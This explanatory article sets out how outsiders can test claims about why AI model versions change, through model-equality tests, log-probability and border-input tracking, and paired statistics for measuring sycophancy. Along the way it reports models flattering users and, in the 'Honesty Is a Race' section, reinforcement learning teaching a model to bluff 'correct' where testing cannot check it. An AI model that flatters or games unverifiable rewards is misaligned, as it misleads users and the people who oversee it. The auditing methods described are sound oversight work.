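# Inferring training causes from black-box comparisons of dated AI model versions

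## Snapshots, training stages and the question being asked

Companies that offer large language models over the internet replace them every few months, and the new version seldom behaves exactly like the old one. It may refuse more often, write shorter answers or agree more readily with whatever the user believes. Many users attribute these changes to a specific cause, such as too much reinforcement learning, training on users' approval, or training on text from another model. Most of the people who make these claims work outside the company, so they can send the model prompts and read its responses but cannot inspect its training. Inferring training causes from black-box comparisons means testing such claims with only that access, by comparing successive versions of a model and reasoning from the differences to their causes. In an early study of version changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior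 Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They measured large changes, including a fall from 84% to 51% in accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers, but did not establish the cause.

### Model names and what an outsider sees

Providers sell access to models through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to a model and receive its response. Each request includes a model name, and the address where the provider answers requests for that name is called an endpoint. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. For example, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Other names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time.

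A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with that generation. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new models behind the alias chat-latest on October 7 and again on November 24. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". Responses collected through an alias a month apart may therefore come from different models, and researchers need to check even a snapshot's name before relying on it in a comparison.

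Researchers outside the company have black-box access. They can send inputs and read outputs, but they cannot see the training data, the internal activations, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) or the intermediate versions between training stages. Some APIs also return the probabilities behind each word, which can reveal changes too small to show in the text. OpenAI does not offer these probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, and does not let users set that model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are. Release notes provide some of the missing information, but they can lack detail. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had included too little in its release notes about an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering.

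### What each stage of training does

A language model goes through several rounds of training before release, each starting from the previous round's weights. Commercial developers describe these rounds only in outline, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a typical process, with the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage.

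Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. For Olmo 3, that was up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. This objective doesn't reward honesty or tact, but the text can still instill a trait, a tendency that shows across many prompts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 45% of two-option test questions. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the data, lowered this to 9%. After identical later training, and with a system prompt asking for good behavior, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added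 documents. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the effect in a commercial assistant could be much weaker. Still, the result shows that traits can come from pretraining as well as from the later stages.

Mid-training comes next and is a shorter run on more specialized text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe its purpose as strengthening mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. The term has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025), and the stage's boundaries are unclear in practice. Olmo 3's mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens includes instruction data and worked reasoning, so the base model, meaning the model before anyone trains it to act as an assistant, has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. Developers can also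 use mid-training to shift a trait with relatively little training. Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement by adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) begins to turn the base model into an assistant. The model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of example prompts with responses to imitate. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If those writers habitually open with a compliment, training pushes the model to do the same, and changing the writers could change its style without anyone at the company intending it.

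Preference training moves the model toward responses that people or other models rate higher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses ready-made pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Raters sometimes favor agreement, so this stage is an obvious candidate cause when a model starts to flatter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that sycophancy comes from preference training.

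Capability RL is reinforcement learning that rewards success on checkable tasks such as mathematics and coding. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how it can teach a model to bluff. In one of their settings, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a checker can confirm, or it can answer "correct", which testing cannot prove. Suppose the reward is *r* for a confirmed failure and *b* for answering "correct", and let *p* be the share of the model's attempts to find a failing input that succeed. On a buggy function, an honest attempt then gets an average reward of *pr*, while bluffing by answering "correct" always gets *b*.

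Across a logic task, two code models and a set of grade-school mathematics problems, no run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly always. Runs with a ratio below 1 did end that way unless the model's attempts improved fast enough. Too high a reward for "buggy" also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An outsider who learns that a company did more capability RL can therefore infer little about whether honesty should have risen or fallen, because that depends on payoffs the outsider cannot see.

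Developers differ in how they order these stages, and some merge them. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the sequence for Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One variant of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT. In 2025, OpenAI described a reinforcement-learning phase whose reward signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In a pipeline like that, preference training and capability RL happen in the same run, so a claim that blames one of them is a claim about reward signals.

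The deployment layer is everything besides the finished weights that shapes the output: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), tools, routing between models, safety filters and the software that runs the model. Changes to this layer can alter behavior without any training. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name fixed but may alter the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. It tells customers that when a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, without changing the models' names.

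### Three different claims

Public arguments about a new model tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the behavior changed, meaning that the same prompts under the same settings now produce different responses. A stronger claim is that the weights changed. The strongest, a stage attribution, is that a particular training stage caused the trait or the change in it.

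A statistical test can settle the first claim while leaving the other two open. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for auditors who have only API access. The auditor gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, scores each response for a behavior such as toxicity, and accumulates evidence that the two sets of scores differ. In trials on three open models, the test detected versions that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, often within hundreds of prompts, and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. But it can't distinguish retraining from a change to the system prompt.

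In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line that limited the length of its answers. The API was unaffected. A user who blamed the decline on a new round of training would have been right that behavior had changed but wrong that the weights had, and any theory about which training stage was responsible would have been irrelevant.

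Attributing a change to a training stage goes further than the other claims because it is a counterfactual claim. Saying that preference training made a new snapshot more flattering means that flattery would have risen less, or not at all, if the company had kept its old preference training and made all its other changes. Outsiders cannot query the model that would have resulted.

### One difference, several hidden changes

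Take an invented case. A company releases a September snapshot to succeed the one from June. A tester shows both the same 500 mediocre short stories. The June snapshot calls 12% of them brilliant, and the September snapshot 31%. Any of the following could be behind the 19-point rise:

- One of the names led to a different model from the one the tester intended.
- The gap is a product of the measurement. Perhaps the judge model, the language model that scored the responses, mistook a warmer tone for flattery.
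- The company edited the default system prompt or a reasoning setting and left the weights alone.
- The September snapshot grew from a new base model, with different pretraining or mid-training text.
- The new SFT examples open with praise.
- Preference training gave more weight to users' thumbs-up clicks.
- A longer run of capability RL wore away some restraint that earlier training had put there, or paid for agreeable answers that nothing checked.

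Several of these can be true together, and their effects need not add up. Suppose only preference training and capability RL changed. Write F(*i*, *j*) for the flattery rate, where *i* is 0 for the old preference training and 1 for the new, and *j* does the same for capability RL. The tester observes F(0,0) = 12% in the June model and F(1,1) = 31% in the September model. If F(1,0) were 14% and F(0,1) were 13%, either change alone would raise the rate by at most 2 points, but undoing either one would remove at least 17 of the 19 points. The share due to preference training would then depend on the comparison used. Adding the new preference training to the June model raises the rate by 2 points, while removing it from the September model lowers the rate by 18. With seven such changes there are 128 possible combinations of old and new, and the tester can query only two of them.

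Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. Its early assessment of that release was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

Training stages also interact, because each one starts from the model the previous one produced. Bottman and Oblomkov ran the same reinforcement learning, at the same payoff, from two versions of a model, one of which had extra training that made its attempts succeed more often. All three runs from that version ended mostly honest, compared with none of the three from the other. In Tice and colleagues' study, a model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI was initially worse than the ordinary model, choosing the misaligned option 51% of the time against 45%, but it did better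 after both had identical post-training. Anyone who compared only the two finished models would have got the direction of the pretraining effect wrong.

A difference between two model versions is easier to trace to a cause when little else changed in training. Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after releasing Olmo 3 and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, so a difference between it and Olmo 3 Think 32B suggests an effect of the longer run. A closed developer could release two versions whose training differs just as little, and outsiders would not know. Different training histories can also produce the same outputs, so even a perfect record of behavior may fit more than one explanation.

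The work of narrowing them down goes in this order:

1. Confirm that each name reaches the model it is supposed to.
2. Measure the change by giving both snapshots the same prompts under the same settings.
3. Reconstruct what differed in training, from public records and from tests of lineage, the chain of models and stages from which a snapshot descends.
4. Choose comparisons that should come out differently depending on which stage was responsible, and see whether other developers' models fit the same pattern.
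5. Try the same reasoning on open models with released checkpoints, and on cases where a developer later disclosed the cause, before deciding how firmly to state a conclusion.

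## Confirming that a dated model name still serves the same model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can confirm that the file is unchanged by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Users who can only reach the model through a dated name can't run this check, and the provider can change the weights, software or hardware behind that name without changing the name.

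### Redirected names

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in the announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Anyone who kept requesting gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 therefore got the May model. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported requesting the March name and finding the May name in the response.

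The redirection did not apply everywhere. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) describes a May 7 request for the free experimental version, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, in which the response still named the March model. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reports later tests on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero. The March and May preview names gave completely different text, token counts and token probabilities, while the March preview and experimental names gave identical ones. So for a time, the same dated name led to different models on two of Google's services.

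A redirected name can hide a real change. One participant in the thread pointed to a public test of recall in long stories. After the redirection, the March and May preview names scored almost the same, while the experimental March name kept its much higher score. A tester who compared only the two preview names would have missed the change, because both led to the same model.

Google staff later wrote in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* that the May name was now redirected as well, to gemini-2.5-pro. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists gemini-2.5-pro as an alias that updates automatically. Google redirected gemini-3-pro-preview to gemini-3.1-pro-preview on March 9, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *pages/changelog.txt* (2026), a copy of Google's release notes. On October 8, Google began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash.

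A provider can change a model's responses without pointing its name to a different model, by moving the model to different hardware, updating the software that runs it, or quantizing it (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save money). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) examined nine companies that sold access to Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only two disclosed any optimization that alters a model's output.

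### Model Equality Testing

A model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so two different answers don't show that the model has changed. The test that Gao and colleagues developed checks whether answers differ more between two endpoints than they do within each one. It works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect about 10 responses to each from a reference. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights. For a closed model, it has to be the same endpoint at an earlier date.
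2. Collect as many responses from the endpoint under test, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two sets of responses.
4. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the real one.

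The formula for the distance is:

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two responses to the same prompt from the reference, *z* and *z*′ are two responses to it from the endpoint under test, and E is an average over responses and prompts. The function *k* measures how similar two responses are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions where both responses have the same token. If two responses from the same endpoint match at 24% of positions on average, and two from different endpoints match at 21%, the MMD is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.06. If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero, apart from sampling noise.

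In simulations with five open models, the test typically detected quantization or watermarking (biasing a model's word choices so that its text can be recognized) about three times in four, with a median power of 77.4%. It did much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It could also detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. A difference on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't reveal what the new training was about.

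Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

Subtle or occasional changes are harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, applied the test to quantized versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and detected them less than 20% of the time. For each of two 70-billion-parameter models, they mixed responses from the original and a quantized version. When 20% of the responses came from the quantized version, the test did no better than chance.

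### Log-probability tracking

Where an API returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, it gives them as logarithms, or log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates for that token. The values fluctuate from request to request even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the log probability of each candidate token. They compare two periods with the statistic

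*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the first and second periods. *S* is thus the average shift per token. Random splits of the pooled data again give the p-value.

The comparison used 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, some barely different from the original. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation. All the methods were worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute and, in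 this experiment, moved the weights far less.

The researchers also used the method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were on open-weight models.

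That imbalance partly reflects which endpoints they monitored, but the rates differ too. Adding up the observation time for each endpoint, they found one change in 9.7 years on OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints and 36 changes in 33.1 years on the other eight providers' endpoints. The sample did not include Anthropic or Google. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, and none gave details, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

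### B3IT

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the rest, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). B3IT uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

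A model computes a score for every token before choosing one. If two tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, then at temperature *T* the first is exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*) times as likely as the second. Tokens with equal scores are equally likely at any temperature, but when *T* is 0.001, a score difference of only 0.01 makes the higher-scoring token about 22,000 times as likely. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can therefore turn a prompt with two possible answers into a prompt with one, though it would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token already scored clearly higher than the rest.

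The method has three steps:

1. Send a large number of very short prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Choose five of these border inputs and collect 50 responses to each as a reference.
3. At every later check, collect three more responses to each and compare the mix of first tokens with the reference.

Using several prompts reduces false alarms. When two tokens are exactly tied, three responses will all begin with the same one a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed.

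Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they let the model reason first. They excluded endpoints costing more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the figure may differ for the most expensive closed models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026.

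The three methods differ widely in price. These are the two teams' estimates for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | What the API must provide | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of the responses | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 |
| B3IT | First token, at a temperature of zero or close to it | $2.20 |

The cheaper methods won't work on every model. GPT-6 Astra lacks both token probabilities and a temperature setting, so Model Equality Testing is the only practical choice of the three. B3IT can also fail when the API hides a model's reasoning, because the model's first token appears there. This happened on two endpoints for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models.

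### What a detected change can mean

None of these tests can show whether a change came from training. In one of the 37 suspected changes, on an endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. A new system prompt can also cause a test to report a change. Altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times in 2025.

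The size of the difference doesn't show whether the model is the same either. Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from Llama-3 8B. That distance alone could not rule out that Perplexity was serving the right model in an unusual way.

A test that finds no difference is also only weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially if a fault affects only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks. At their worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance even when an alteration affected 20% of requests. Their experiment involved a different kind of alteration, but a small test could easily miss a fault that affects 16% of requests.

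Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that open models usually gave only their family name and developer. Direct questions about their size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could often make a model claim to be another company's model.

After an alarm, a tester can check the provider's changelog for that date and try the same model name on another service, as the Gemini developers did with Vertex AI. The tester also needs to know whether the change affects the trait under study. The behavior-shift test by Richter and colleagues can help with this and lets the tester set a tolerance for small differences.

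The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. A small neural network, trained on the results so far, predicts how the two models' scores will differ on the next prompts. Correct predictions increase the stake and wrong ones reduce it. If the behavior has changed by no more than the tolerance, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the stake after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary test doesn't allow this. If a tester runs one every week for a year with a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing changes.

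### Why results from an app don't carry over to the API

Many complaints about new versions come from people using a chat app, whose deployment layer can differ from the API's. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) measured the app's effect by giving four models the same prompts through their APIs and their consumer apps, collecting 57,000 responses.

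The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One set contained 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o scored each response for three habits: validating the user, softening criticism, and accepting the user's account of the situation. A second set contained 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side. Klem and Peters counted a model as morally sycophantic on a conflict if it told both sides they were not at fault. They submitted each prompt once through the API at its default settings and three times through the app, each time in a new conversation.

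| Model | All four measures, API | All four measures, app | Moral sycophancy, API | Moral sycophancy, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The overall gap between app and API was about 18 points for Claude and ChatGPT, almost as large as the 19-point rise between snapshots in the invented short-story example. The gap was in the opposite direction for DeepSeek, so no single correction could convert app results into API results. Setting the API's temperature to zero, which was possible for three of the models, did not change which differences were statistically significant.

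The judge model's scores are open to some doubt. In a sample of responses on which two human raters agreed, the raters found that 30% accepted the user's account uncritically, while GPT-4o found that 52% did. This doubt doesn't affect the moral measure, which uses the tested models' own verdicts and shows large gaps for all four models. The study can't show which feature of the apps caused the gaps.

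The model behind an app can also change during a study. On May 5, 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default. The researchers had to set their software to select GPT-5.3 explicitly so that both sets of ChatGPT responses would come from the same model.

### What to record and keep fixed

A comparison between snapshots is much easier to defend if the tester saves the following with every response:

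- The model name in the request and the name in the reply. Gemini's API gives the second in a field called modelVersion. It can reveal a redirection immediately, although it is only the provider's own label.
- The provider and the service, since the Gemini API and Vertex AI once served different models under one name.
- The date and time, for matching against changelogs and incident reports.
- The full system prompt, or a note that there was none.
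- The temperature and other sampling settings, or a note that the API does not allow them. The exact value matters. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many providers' endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at one just above it, and has no firm explanation.
- The reasoning setting. Klem and Peters set Gemini's API to low reasoning effort to match the app's fast mode, but had no way to control reasoning effort for ChatGPT.
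- The tools available to the model. A web search, for example, can bring in pages that did not exist when the tester queried the earlier snapshot.

All of these except the names and dates should be the same for both snapshots. Alternating requests between the two also helps, because a temporary fault in shared software is then likely to affect both.

The tester also needs a fixed set of control prompts, unrelated to the trait, to send to each snapshot before, during and after the main collection. Model Equality Testing used 25 prompts with 10 responses per prompt, which is a reasonable starting point. For a closed model, the tester should collect the first batch soon after release, because this becomes impossible once the provider retires the snapshot, as Google did with gemini-2.0-flash-001 on June 1, 2026. If a snapshot's control responses change partway through a study, the tester should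 analyze the data from before and after the change separately.

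## Measuring a change in behavior with matched prompts

After confirming that two names lead to different snapshots, a tester can measure how their behavior differs. In a matched-prompt comparison, the tester gives both snapshots the same prompts under the same settings and compares the two responses to each prompt. Random variation in the responses and errors in the judge model's scoring can each produce a score gap of several points between snapshots that behave identically.

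### Designing the comparison

The trait's definition has to be narrow enough that two people would usually agree on whether a given response shows the trait. "Sycophancy" is too broad. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 commercial models for a verdict on short moral stories, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked again. When the user confidently stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pushback, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 13 points more often. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the increases were 5 points for GPT-5 mini and 22 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ranking the models by how much stated opinions changed their verdicts gave an order almost uncorrelated with the ranking for mild disputes. A report that a new snapshot is "more sycophantic" therefore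 has to specify which kind of pressure changes its answers more often than it changed the earlier snapshot's.

The tone of a response can also fail to match its content. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model the results of a study whose apparent effect had another explanation, and asked for the harshest possible criticism. In 25 of 30 responses, the tone was more negative than the data justified, but the conclusion was right in all 30.

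The tester needs prompts that give the trait a chance to appear and control prompts that don't. A good control differs from its matching prompt in only one respect. Huang and Zhang made their controls by deleting only the line of pushback. These controls show how often a model changes its verdict just because it is asked again. If a new snapshot's score rises as much on the control prompts as on the others, either the change is broader than the trait or the judge is reacting to a new style.

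Prompts should also allow the measured behavior to become either more or less frequent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small open models on known amounts of harmful medical advice to see how well questions could detect the effect. One set of questions tested whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require. With reasoning on, one of the models already did so about 95% of the time, so the questions could have detected very little improvement.

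The full procedure is:

1. Write down the definition, the prompts and the planned analysis before looking at the new snapshot's responses.
2. Send the prompts to both snapshots in the same period and in random order, with the settings from the previous section held fixed. Kaplan's scores for one unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers.
3. Collect at least two responses to each prompt from each snapshot.
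4. Remove the model names, shuffle the responses and pass them to the judge. If the judge sees two responses side by side, randomize which comes first.
5. Have people label some of the responses without seeing the model names or the judge's labels.
6. Compare the snapshots prompt by prompt.

Where the API allows it, the tester should do all this with reasoning both on and off, because reasoning can hide a change. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and another on correct advice only. With reasoning off, the first was 30 percentage points less likely to turn down the extra resources or influence. With reasoning on, the gap was about 1 point, too small to tell from noise. The training may have affected mainly direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning, so a developer's own retraining might not produce such a large difference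 between the two settings.

### The size of the change and its standard error

Suppose a tester writes 400 prompts in which the user makes a false claim, and the judge marks each response that agrees with it. These invented results count one response per snapshot:

| | New snapshot agrees | New snapshot doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot agrees | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Old snapshot doesn't | 44 | 308 | 352 |
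| Total | 72 | 328 | 400 |

The old snapshot agrees on 12% of prompts and the new one on 18%, a difference of 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two ways to calculate its standard error. The better one uses the pairing. For each prompt, let *d* be 1 if only the new snapshot agrees, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they behave alike. The average of *d* is (44 − 20)/400 = 0.06. Its square is 1 on the 64 prompts where the snapshots differ and 0 on the rest, so the average of *d*² is 64/400 = 0.16. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

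Var(*d*) = 0.16 − 0.06² = 0.1564

Paired standard error = √(0.1564/400) = 0.0198, or about 2.0 points

Someone who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate sets of prompts. A yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the two variances add:

Unpaired standard error = √((0.12 × 0.88 + 0.18 × 0.82)/400) = 0.0252, or about 2.5 points

Pairing helps because both snapshots tend to fail on the same prompts. If the two sets of results were unrelated, only about 9 prompts would appear in the top-left cell (0.12 × 0.18 × 400), but there are 28. The paired calculation removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Without pairing, the tester would need about 650 prompts for the same precision.

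The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.1 to 9.9 points. A rough check uses only the 64 prompts where the snapshots differ. If nothing had changed, each would be equally likely to count for either snapshot, so the expected count for the new snapshot would be 32, with a standard deviation of 4. The actual count of 44 is three standard deviations higher.

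A tester can use the same standard error to estimate how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as the smallest change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 5.5 points, so the test would usually have missed a real change of 3 points. Halving the minimum takes four times as many prompts. A tester who finds no difference should therefore report how large a change could still exist.

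### Repeated samples and reworded prompts

Some of the 64 disagreements may be luck, since either snapshot might have answered differently on another try. Miller separates this noise from the variation between prompts. If *V* is the variance of a model's average score from prompt to prompt, *S* is the average variance among repeated answers to one prompt, and the tester collects *K* answers to each of *n* prompts, then

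Variance of the overall score = (*V* + *S*/*K*)/*n*

In Miller's example, where the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, sampling two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because it doesn't reduce *V*.

The gain is often larger when the two models are similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most of the noise left after pairing usually came from randomness in the models' answers. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half of the questions must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each question reduces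 it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a poor substitute for sampling more answers per prompt, because it changes the behavior under study. Miller also shows that it can increase the variation between prompts, which extra answers per prompt can't remove.

Repeated samples also let the tester compare a snapshot with itself. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, notes that one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Kaplan ran this check on 40 model configurations. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. If a tester's intervals exclude zero much more often than that in this check, they are too narrow.

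A result should also hold when the question is reworded. Kaplan had a language model write six versions of most questions. Huang and Zhang reworded all their lines of pushback and tried them on 80 new stories, and the models' ranking on opinions again differed from their ranking on disputes.

But rewordings of the same question are not independent evidence. Suppose the 400 prompts in the example were 100 questions in four wordings each. Kaplan found that similarity between versions of a question could triple the variance of a comparison. Tripling it here would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 3.4 points, and the 95% interval would include zero. The tester can avoid overstating the precision by averaging the results for each question's four wordings and treating the 100 averages as the data.

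### When the judge makes different mistakes on each snapshot

The calculation so far assumes the judge's labels are correct. Suppose instead that the judge catches 90% of responses that agree with the false claim, and that its false-positive rate is 5% on the old snapshot and 9% on the new one. The rate is higher on the new snapshot because its style is warmer, and the judge can mistake a phrase like "I can see why you'd think that" for agreement.

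Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate *θ* and the rate *r* that the judge reports, where *s* is the share of true cases it catches and *f* is its false-positive rate:

*r* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

For the old snapshot, 0.12 = 0.90*θ* + 0.05(1 − *θ*), so the true rate *θ* is 0.07/0.85, or 8.2%. If the new snapshot had the same true rate, the judge's measured rate would be 0.90 × 0.082 + 0.09 × 0.918, or 15.7%. The measured rate would rise by 3.7 points with no change in the trait, which is more than half of the 6-point rise in the example.

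Solving the equation for the new snapshot gives a true rate of 0.09/0.81, or 11.1%, and so a true rise of 2.9 points. Even if the tester knew the error rates exactly, this estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could now explain a result that had looked clear.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. They may not be, because retraining often alters a model's style, and a judge's biases can depend on style. Comparing a snapshot with itself can't reveal this problem, since both samples share the same style.

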